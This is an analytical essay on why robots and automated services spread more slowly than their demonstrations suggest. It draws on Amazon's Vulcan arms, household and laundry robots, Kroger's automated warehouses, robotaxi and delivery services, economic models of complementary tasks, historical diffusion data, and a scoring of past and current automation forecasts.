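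Cooking did worst of the household tasks. Zippy, a robot that professional chefs use, cooks meat at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Mistakes are harder to fix in cooking than in tidying, because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again. Food delivery got a pilot grade because robots already carry orders for paying customers.

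The grades partly depend on how Epoch AI defined each task. A laundry robot is allowed to take ten times as long as a person and doesn't have to unbutton a shirt before folding it. A cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and cooking might have scored higher under a looser definition.

### Amazon's Vulcan

Picking items got the top grade because of two machines. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers. Amazon's Vulcan is a set of fixed arms that works in an area closed to people, putting products into fabric shelving units called pods and taking them out. Amazon mixes unrelated products in each bin of a pod and stretches elastic bands across the front to hold them in while a mobile robot carries the pod. Vulcan has to get past the bands and then deal with whatever is already in the bin.

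*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vulcan fills a pod. A person takes items out of plastic crates, checks them for damage and puts them on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells. Each cell holds up to 32 items in a rack. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and the software estimates how much room each bin would have if the robot pushed the contents aside. It then chooses an item and a bin where the item is likely to fit without taking too long to stow. One machine hooks the bin's elastic bands open. The main arm grips the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts built into them, uses a thin metal plank to make space, and feeds the item into the bin. Because Vulcan has a separate tool for each step, it does not need anything as versatile as a human hand.

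Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by Vulcan to stow an item in a working warehouse. Vulcan succeeded 85.9% of the time. In 9.3% of attempts it could not insert the item but kept hold of it, so it lost only time. The other 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, though Vulcan damaged something in only 0.24% of attempts. Its success rate was 91% when it could use free space and 67% when it first had to push other items aside.

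In March 2025, each robot stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. One person feeds three robots, so an hour of that person's work puts away about 670 items, nearly three times as many as stowing by hand. But at these failure rates, each robot would drop about ten items an hour, which someone has to pick up. Hudson and colleagues conclude that expanding the system will require a disproportionate focus on reducing defects.

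Picking is harder than stowing in one respect, because the robot must retrieve the particular item a customer ordered, whereas a stowing robot can choose whichever item fits. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a system whose software first checks photographs of the bins and sends human workers the requests that look too difficult. The robot then opens the bands, grips the item with suction and pulls it on to a conveyor that rises to meet the bin. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80% of customer requests. Over six months it processed more than 12,000 orders, with a success rate above 90%.

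That rate covers only the items the robot tried to pull out. BTW Media reports that the warehouse sent 6,561 requests to the picking station between January and March 2025. The robot attempted 5,157 of them and completed 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests. In two thirds of the requests it did not complete, the robot never tried because the software failed to plan a pick. Neither percentage includes requests that had already gone to people. If 80% of all requests suit the robot and it completes 71.5% of those, it does about 57% of the picking.

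Refusing a risky pick makes sense because a bad grasp can damage the product. But a mobile robot then has to carry the whole pod to a human worker, and 虎嗅网 notes that these extra trips can add to floor congestion.

These results do not fit Epoch AI's top grade well. Epoch AI defines the picking task as requiring more than 99% reliability, and it cites interviews with roboticists who said warehouse deployments reach at least that level. Vulcan fell well short of 99% in early 2025 by any count. The roboticists may have had simpler work in mind, such as Stretch's unloading of boxes. Vulcan had reached commercial use, but people had to finish much of its work.

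In Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany, Amazon uses its Vulcan robot on the rows that are hardest for people to reach. These are the top rows, about eight feet up, where staff would otherwise need a stepladder, and the rows just above the floor (Amazon). Hudson and colleagues estimate that using the robot for the top rows alone would raise human stowing rates by 4.5%. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores (Digital Commerce 360).

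Amazon has expanded Vulcan gradually. In May 2025 the pilot in Spokane had six stowing robots, and Amazon planned to add 30 there and a larger number in Germany. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice president for robotics, expected wider use in 2027, according to 虎嗅网. Amazon also expected to more than double its total number of robotic arms during 2026. It has dropped at least one other system. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms, but four months later Amazon added a note saying it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations.

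### From towels to household chores

A commercial laundry shares one advantage with a warehouse, in that the same task repeats all day. Epoch AI reports that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels met the quality standard. In a 24-hour run, DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins without human help, at about 60% of human speed.

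A 1% failure rate on that many towels means about 2,000 bad folds, or 22 a day. If a person needs 20 seconds to refold each one, the failures add less than eight minutes of work a day. Towels are a good first product for a folding robot because they are nearly uniform and a failure does little harm.

Mixed clothing is harder. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general robot models, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. If a T-shirt is inside out, its robot takes about 20 times as long as a person.

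The company also tested its general model on hard chores from a challenge called the Robot Olympics, such as unlocking a door with a key, and the model succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The company had collected less than nine hours of training data for most of these chores, so more data would probably raise the score. But even after some training on each chore, the model could not do them reliably.

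A household robot can work slowly, so it could retry a task after failing. If each attempt succeeded 52% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would succeed within three attempts 89% of the time and within four 95% of the time. Epoch AI thinks a $20,000 robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, and retries could bring these chores close to that standard. But attempts are not independent, because a robot that cannot grip one kind of key will probably fail again with the same key. The robot also has to notice that it has failed, and retrying does not help if it has broken a plate.

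Trained staff work nearby, so Vulcan can skip almost a fifth of the requests it receives. When a household robot skips a chore, the owner has to do it. Vulcan is also given the name, size and approximate weight of each item, but nobody keeps such a list for a kitchen cupboard.

A robot also has less work to do in a home. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $11 a day. If it works one hour a day at a fifth of a person's speed, it saves 12 minutes of labour, so each hour saved costs about $55. If it works four hours a day, the cost falls to about $14, before repairs. Epoch AI calculates that a household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the robot's price in about two years, but this assumes that the robot replaces the cleaner completely. At $130,000, Epoch AI's price for a humanoid robot from the company Figure, the same household would need 14 years.

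### Kroger's automated warehouses

Automated warehouses can also have too little work, even when their machines do what they were designed to do. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three of its automated grocery warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida (Kroger, 2025). It had run them with the British company Ocado under a partnership that began in 2018 (Mistry, *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*). Five others stayed open, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan (Retail Customer Experience, 2025).

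Kroger attributed the $2.6 billion charge to the closures and to an automated network that was "not meeting financial expectations". It did not report a technical failure. Its online sales had grown by double digits for five quarters in a row. It expected its new plan to add about $400 million to its online operating profit in 2026.

Under that plan, Kroger relies more on its ordinary shops and on the delivery companies Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats, in effect replacing some of its robots with people who collect orders from supermarket shelves. Shops are closer to customers than a few large warehouses, and Kroger says some orders can arrive in as little as 30 minutes. It will keep using automated warehouses where demand is denser, and will test cheaper automation inside busy shops.

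In The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*, Tom Andersson, a warehouse automation expert at the research company STIQ, compared automated warehouses to factories because they need a minimum throughput to make money. Suppose a warehouse costs $30 million a year to own and run, however many orders it ships, and paying someone to pick an order in a shop costs $12. At 3 million orders a year, the warehouse costs $10 an order, less than picking in the shop. At 2 million, it costs $15 an order, or $6 million a year more than paying people to pick in the shop. Planning can take three years, according to Andersson, so the company may have to commit to the building long before it knows how many orders it will get.

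Kroger's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the company has not published the number of orders at each site or the cost of maintaining the machines, which may have been higher than it expected. The Irish Times reports that the business case for Ocado's warehouses seems stronger in densely populated Britain, which supports the explanation that Kroger's orders were too spread out.

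By Kroger's account, the three sites were not an overhang, because using the machines was unprofitable. The main limit was probably too few orders within reach of each building, much as Serve Robotics lacked paid work for its pavement robots. Faster robots would have solved that problem only if they also made the whole warehouse much cheaper.

### Will general robot models solve the transfer problem?

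Developers train general robot models on large, varied datasets before adapting them to a particular task. One common kind takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers hope that robots trained this way will need much less training for each new object or building, just as language models can handle questions that were not in their training data.

There is some evidence that general models help robots transfer skills to new tasks and homes. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, adapted to particular tasks, with models trained on a single task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it did almost as well as a model trained in those homes. A later version folded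 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Epoch AI, which reports these results, considers general models the most promising way to solve the transfer problem.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is among the most optimistic. He said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later that the equivalent moment for physical AI was nearly here. He also predicted human-level humanoid robots in 2026. Nvidia sells chips for training and running such robots, so it would profit if customers believed him.

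Tinelli expects deployment to take longer. Robot training data covers only scattered parts of the range of possible interactions, so a model may behave well in one situation and badly in a slightly different one. The model also has little basis for judging when a situation is unlike its training data, and may carry on with a mistake. When something breaks, engineers often cannot tell why the model acted as it did, which makes downtime longer.

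Even a very good model would leave some of the work undone. Tinelli argues that factories often need new wiring and a new layout before a robot can work well in them, and that somebody has to guarantee the whole system keeps running. Tinelli thinks the specialists who install such systems may become more important in the near term, because they will have to manage the uncertainty the models introduce.

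Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, by Ajay Kulkarni of the software company Tiger Data, adds that hands are a problem. Human hands have more than 20 independent movements, while most working robots use simple two-jawed grippers, and robot hands with several fingers tend to break. Kulkarni also points to a shortage of robot data, because 97.6% of π0.5's training data came from sources other than the robot it was to control. But that figure can also support the optimists, since it suggests that a robot can learn a great deal from other robots and from people.

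The companies' customers still buy narrow products. Skild AI has raised about $1.4 billion to build one model for any robot, yet Kulkarni reports that its early revenue comes almost entirely from specific jobs such as security, inspection and warehouse work. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, told AFP that humanoids were "a bit of doing technology for technology's sake" (SpaceDaily). He was objecting to the robot's shape, though, and Amazon uses a general model on Sparrow, one of its special-purpose arms.

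Much of the disagreement is about how fast failure rates will fall. To get from 52% success to the towel robot's 99%, a household model must cut its failures by a factor of 48. That would take between five and six years if failures halved every year, but less than a year and a half if they halved every three months. One result from Amazon supports the slower view. A model trained on the company's picking records cut the failure rate of its parcel-sorting arm, Robin, from 7.7% to 6.3%, a reduction of less than a fifth. But that was a small model in 2023, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers now use.

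Better transfer could also help Kroger. If a robot could work in an ordinary shop, the chain could add robots one at a time and would not have to find enough orders to keep a new warehouse busy. Park and colleagues note that supermarket shelves are in one way easier to pick from than Amazon's bins, because shops keep similar products together and a robot can usually take the one in front. But a shop robot would have to work safely among customers and run for much longer than Spot's 90 minutes between charges.

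## What held each case back

Kroger's warehouses had too few orders, and household robots lack skill. Most of the other services fall between these two cases. The table below lists the year each company first showed its machine in public, the year it first sold the service with nobody on board or alongside, and the current scale. It also lists the condition that most likely limits use now, or limited it when the service closed, with a rating of the evidence for it.

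| Case | First public demonstration | First paid service without a person on board or alongside | Present scale | Most likely binding constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Scout, FedEx Roxo | 2019 | None | Dropped in 2022 | Cost, set against what the robots would soon earn | Weak: short company statements |
| Starship | 2015 | By 2019 | Over 3,000 robots, about 2 million deliveries a year | Orders per robot | Moderate: company totals, no accounts |
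| Serve | 2018 | By 2022 | 2,000 pavement robots, well under half of them active | Coordination with the delivery apps | Moderate: full accounts, no reliability figures by city |
| Amazon's Rivr robot | By 2025 | None | A test in Austin | Skill, since it still needs an escort | Moderate: Amazon's account and a witness's video |
| Waymo | 2015 | 2020 | At least 3,800 cars, half a million rides a week | Skill on freeways; cost or fleet size on other streets | Strong for freeways, weak for other streets |
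| Cruise | By 2017 | By 2023 | Closed | Permission, then the cost of improving the car | Strong |
| Tesla | 2024 | 2026 | Over 1,300 cars | Reliability, at least until mid-2026 | Moderate: long use of monitors, few crash details |
| Apollo Go | By 2015 | 2022 | 34 million km a quarter | Permission in Wuhan; unclear elsewhere | Strong for Wuhan only |
| Amazon Vulcan | 2025 | None; staff feed it | Early use at two sites | Failure rate | Strong: 100,000 labelled attempts |
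| Kroger's warehouses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Five of eight sites open | Orders within reach | Moderate: company's explanation, no site figures |
| Household robots | Various | None | Laboratory tests | Reliability and transfer | Strong |

Starship, Serve, Waymo and Apollo Go each took about four to seven years to go from a public demonstration to an unaccompanied paid service. Tesla looks much faster because it gave its first public driverless rides only in 2024, after years of selling driver-assistance software. Those rides were on a film studio's lot, while Waymo's 2015 passenger rode alone on public streets. Most of these services also stayed small for years after they began, so the wait for a working machine explains only part of the low use.

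The evidence is strongest where a regulator acted or researchers counted failures. Bans are public, but companies mostly keep their prices, costs and idle hours private. This makes a lack of skill or permission easier to identify than high costs or weak demand, so the table may understate how often a service is too expensive to expand.

### Places chosen or built for the machine

Each service that reached a large scale started in a place that its operator had chosen, mapped or rebuilt, which removed much of the difficulty in advance. Starship started on campuses, Waymo in the mapped suburbs of Phoenix, and Apollo Go in a city whose officials wanted it. Amazon keeps people out of Vulcan's working area and gives the software a record of every item.

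Besides smooth ground, the campuses gave Starship permission to operate, many orders in a small area and help from staff. These advantages were still there for Avride after Starship left.

A site that suits the machine also needs enough demand. Kroger's warehouses suited their machines, but three of them had too few orders nearby.

Companies also tend to enter the easiest places first, so their early results probably overstate how well they will do later. Excluding software income, Serve's revenue per available hour fell by about half as it expanded from one city to 20. Waymo's cars outside California give about half as many rides a day as its cars in California, though many of the services outside California are new. The best counterevidence is from Finland, where Starship's robots work on ordinary city streets.

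### How the constraint moves

In most of the cases, the main limit was skill at first, then permission, and then cost or orders. Waymo, for example, spent years on its software, then waited for permits in San Diego, and now has permission to operate in far more of California than it has cars to serve.

The obstacles come in this order because a regulator is unlikely to approve a car that cannot drive, and a company cannot learn what a large service costs until it is allowed to run one. But the order can reverse. Cruise and Baidu had permission and lost it when their cars handled an emergency badly, and Waymo lost access to freeways in the same way. FedEx gave up on Roxo over doubts about its near-term value before the robot had a regular route.

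Removing one constraint often exposes the next. Once Serve had enough robots, it ran short of orders, and its high hourly cost was the next constraint. Rivr's machine can climb to the front door, so Amazon's constraint is now the need for a safety worker to walk beside it.

The later constraints existed all along. Waymo's cars were already expensive in 2015, but cheaper cars would not have carried more passengers while the software still needed a specialist at the wheel.

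### When every step is needed

Economists call inputs complementary when each one makes the others more valuable. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. If *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, total output is

*Y* = (*Y*₁ʳ + *Y*₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes r negative. Output would then equal the amount of one task if every other task were infinitely plentiful, and it is lower when the others are finite. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smallest of the *Y*s, so the slowest step alone limits output.

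With σ = ½, r is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). This describes one machine that does its steps in turn. A step that takes half an hour can happen twice an hour, so 1/*Y*₁ is the time the first step takes, and the denominator adds up the times for all the steps.

The figures in this example are invented but resemble Serve's. A pavement robot is available for 12 hours a day and makes two deliveries, which is six hours per delivery. It spends 30 minutes of that driving, 10 minutes waiting at the kitchen and the kerb, and 320 minutes waiting for an order. The table shows the effect of doubling the robot's driving speed, first with that wait for an order and then with shorter ones.

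| Wait for each order | Deliveries a day | Deliveries a day at twice the driving speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4% |
| 80 minutes | 6.0 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 14.4 | 20.6 | 43% |

At the start, a robot that drives twice as fast makes only 4% more deliveries, whereas halving the wait for orders would add 80%. If the district has a fixed number of orders, even the 4% is too high, because faster robots just wait longer for the next order.

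Once orders come quickly, the same improvement in driving is worth ten times as much. Engineers can therefore improve one part for years with little visible effect until somebody fixes another, as in Sandberg's hardware overhang.

Computers are the standard example of a plentiful input with modest effects. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), this is because people still have to decide what the computer should work on.

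A related model is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the accident to introduce weak links. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, *O-Ring Automation*, the qualities of the steps multiply, as the seven conditions for a robot delivery did in the earlier example. Doubling the quality of any step doubles output, but perfecting a step that already succeeds 90% of the time raises output by only a ninth.

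Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so it may have to make several changes together or none. This fits the delivery robots well, because Serve's countertop device is of little use to a restaurant without robots nearby, and the robots are less useful without the device.

Hand-offs between people and machines are another reason to automate neighbouring steps together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to carry out consecutive steps, and that it does a smaller share of a job when the steps it suits are scattered. Vulcan has a physical form of this problem, because each pick it declines leads to an extra trip.

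*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck strictly, as a task for which output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task done, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that some physical tasks meet this definition. In practice, a bottleneck may not last, because a company can sometimes get rid of a task that it cannot automate. For example, a delivery no longer involves stairs if the customer comes down to the kerb.

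### The electric motor in the factory

Factory owners similarly had to redesign their work to get much out of electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change step by step. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them.

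At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Then they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally each machine its own motor. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

Using a motor for each group of machines typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of the product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Even free power would have changed little, just as faster driving does little for a robot with no orders.

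The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, owners could arrange them in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Devine quotes an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The manufacturers who reported such gains were early enthusiasts, so the typical factory may have gained less.

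Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor cite, used this history to explain why computers took so long to raise productivity. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) describes a surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, when motors on individual machines became common. In an earlier passage, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David attributed the delay to existing factories, which were unprofitable to replace while they still worked.

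Robot delivery today resembles the stage when factories had electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. Uber Eats and its restaurants organised arrival times, kitchen equipment and handovers around human couriers, and robots have to fit those arrangements. David notes that factories often paid for the new system on top of the old one while they were switching. Delivery apps similarly pay for both robots and couriers, because robots cannot take every order.

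The parallel supports the claim that a new machine can bring small gains until people rearrange the work around it, but it is a weaker guide to how long that takes. The usual count of 40 years starts with Edison's first power station, but by David's account the main components of a general electricity supply were not in place until around 1902–03. The real price of power fell by just 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Much of the delay therefore came from ordinary engineering and high prices. From 1903, electric motors took about 20 years to provide most of the power in factories.

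Robots also differ from motors in ways that could slow their spread. A robot may fail in a new city, whereas a motor that worked in one factory would generally work in the next. Serve also needs restaurants, apps and city councils to cooperate, while a factory owner could move the machines without asking anyone.

David warned against using the comparison to predict how long a new technology will take to spread. Motors inside American factories gained on other sources of power by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers gained on other equipment by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. David thought this close match was probably a coincidence, and argued that the path of a new technology depends on private and public decisions that nobody has made yet.

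### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. In the 2008 version, the average was 47 years but the median was only 35, because a few very long delays raised the average.

Comin and Hobijn infer when a country adopted a technology from the shape of its later growth. Growth is steep at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep in a given year probably started recently. For American steam and motor ships, the method estimates that adoption began in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The method works only with good data, and about a third of the estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use.

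Newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years faster on average, a trend that began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies and reports an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Differences between technologies account for about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

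Electric cars had a lag of 37 years, nearly as long as that of petrol cars, although the data cover only 21 countries. The 37 years start from a 1973 General Motors prototype, when electric cars were far from being a good purchase. The lag therefore includes years of engineering as well as years of slow adoption, as does the time since a robot's first demonstration.

These lags support the general point that long delays are normal, especially for machines that need new equipment on the ground. They offer little evidence about robots' prospects in the countries where they already work, because an adoption lag ends when a technology arrives. Driverless taxis have arrived in the United States and China, but their use remains low. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, treats the amount of use as a separate quantity, the intensity of adoption. Intensity can stay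 low long after arrival. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

The samples also leave out failures. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so nothing like Roxo appears in the data. The 4G data count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, which helps explain the very short lag.

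### When use did jump

The best historical evidence for an overhang comes from technologies that had everything they needed except one piece. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, gives the example of ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The internet, phones and computers it needed were already there. By contrast, WIPO notes that electric cars have had to wait for charging stations.

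Genetically modified cotton is a closer comparison to the robots because it also needed regulatory approval. It took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, which WIPO attributes partly to a simpler approval process. South African farmers may also have learned from American experience. Before farmers can plant them, genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval.

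The clearest example among the robots is Avride's quick takeover of Starship's campuses in 2026, though it only restored an earlier level of use.

Waymo started a new service in San Diego within weeks of getting permission, but with only dozens of cars. Unlike a chatbot, a taxi service needs more cars and places to charge them as it grows, so ending a ban can start growth that is still gradual.

San Francisco is the most useful comparison because Waymo and Cruise got the same permission there in August 2023. The need for a permit had held both companies back, but only Waymo, whose car was ready, achieved lasting growth after getting permission.

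## What the cases imply for forecasts of automation

By August 2023, when Waymo and Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, most of the dates that companies had set for driverless cars had already passed. But some forecasts by people who doubted those dates now look years too slow.

### A million robotaxis in 2020

In April 2019 Musk told investors that he felt "very confident" Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. He expected more than a million of them on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Owners would add their cars to an app that competed with Uber, and Tesla would keep 25–30% of the revenue.

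Reports of the event differ over what the million counted. Fortune (2019) wrote that more than a million Teslas would have the technology by mid-2020, ready for the company to turn on. SiliconANGLE (2019) quoted Musk as promising "over a million cars with full self-driving, software, everything" within a year. A car with the right cameras is still far from driving itself, and further from carrying paying passengers. Tesla did not give paid rides without a monitor until January 2026, and in early December it had about 1,300 taxis by the count Kothari cites, or 0.13% of a million. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 now includes a target of a million robotaxis.

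Musk allowed about a year for the software, but it took almost seven years to reach its first unmonitored paid rides. He also wrongly allowed almost no time for the service to grow afterwards. Tesla's fleet would pass a million in 2036 if it doubled every year from now on, or in 2031 if it doubled every six months.

Forecasters can still confuse registering a driverless car with putting it into service when they count today's taxis. On 17 November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321 (凤凰网, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). The register does not show whether a car has begun to carry passengers, and Tesla's Texas total is higher than Kothari's figure for its whole national fleet. Comparisons also depend on the place and week chosen. Musk declared victory in October after Tesla's taxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week,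 but Waymo was driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026).

### The industry's other dates

Other companies had set dates before Musk did. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported the plans of Ford and BMW, and PlasticsToday later looked back at Ford's and Honda's. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* listed several more.

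| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed; Baidu runs driverless taxis instead |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully driverless cars | 2021 | Missed; Waymo gives under 1% of American ride-hailing trips |
| Ford, 2016 | A commercial fleet with no steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Tesla's Cybercab does this on a small scale |
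| BMW, 2016 | An entirely autonomous car on the road | 2021 | Missed |
| Honda | Driverless cars in Tokyo for the Olympics | 2020 | Missed |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road, not all fully autonomous | 2020 | Missed for fully driverless cars |

Most of these companies made their forecasts after Google's project had driven a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. A real demonstration therefore supported their optimism, but most of the forecasts were about products on sale or in wide use, which take much longer to achieve than a demonstration.

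The product also changed. Baidu meant a car that a family would buy and send anywhere, but the companies that succeeded built taxi services, which can stay within a mapped district and return to a depot every night. Anyone scoring the forecasts has to decide whether such a service fulfills them.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics, keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 had fallen due by the start of 2026 and none had come true. Brooks chose the list to show how strong the hype was, and cautious predictions seldom make news, so these 20 are probably worse than the industry's average guess. Even so, bad luck alone doesn't explain why all 18 were too optimistic.

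### Where the sceptics went wrong

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, which makes them hard to get wrong. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 10%, so the prediction will almost certainly hold, yet Brooks admits he was far too optimistic. The gap between the predicted date and the event, in either direction, is a better measure of a forecaster than the number of correct predictions.

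By that standard, Brooks's largest error about taxis was being too pessimistic. He predicted that no driverless taxi service before 2032 would let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even in a limited part of one city. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", which had arrived eight years early. He does not count his prediction as clearly wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and Waymo often chooses where to stop.

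That objection is fair if "driverless" means that no person is ever involved. It matters less for predicting use, because a service that needs occasional help can still be reliable and cheap enough to expand. Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. Waymo's California figures for mid-2026 imply that its cars got help about once every 200 miles, although they may leave out help given to moving cars.

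Brooks also underestimated Waymo's expansion in 2026. He expected it to grow from five American cities to ten during the year, but Compton reported that it had opened in 14 by 2 September. His older prediction, that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, still looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong.

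Brooks's verdict on Tesla became outdated faster. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that a taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, according to Bonk, and in September Cybercabs joined the service there. Tesla is still much smaller than Waymo and has published little about its crashes, as Brooks could reply, but its service is real because it is open to paying passengers in several cities.

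His prediction about delivery robots shows how much can depend on the definition. He predicted that a robot able to carry a package from a vehicle and put it inside a house's front door would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything that could cover the last ten yards from the street. But Rivr's robot had carried parcels to the doorstep in a 2025 trial in Austin, with an employee alongside. It did not go inside, so his prediction still stands, but his 2026 remark was too broad.

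Other sceptics relied too much on one company's failure. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the doubters as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo was still driving in San Francisco. The article also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be near. AI companies have since grown much larger.

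The sceptics were mostly right about how hard the problems were, but they missed that a company could avoid some of them. Waymo used maps, a limited operating domain and remote helpers, and most robot couriers avoid stairs by asking the customer to come down. Optimists more often wrongly assumed that nothing else would take long once a machine worked.

### What the current forecasts predict

Two groups with very different expectations published on 10 November 2026. The first was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In its new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers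 than the best human team in the world without AI.

They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI could automate all white-collar work. Both milestones are about when AI becomes capable, not when hospitals, law firms or delivery companies would have changed how they work.

The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at less than 4%. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

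The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November they thought that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November he expected automated researchers, a harder milestone, a year before the date he had given in April for automated software engineers.

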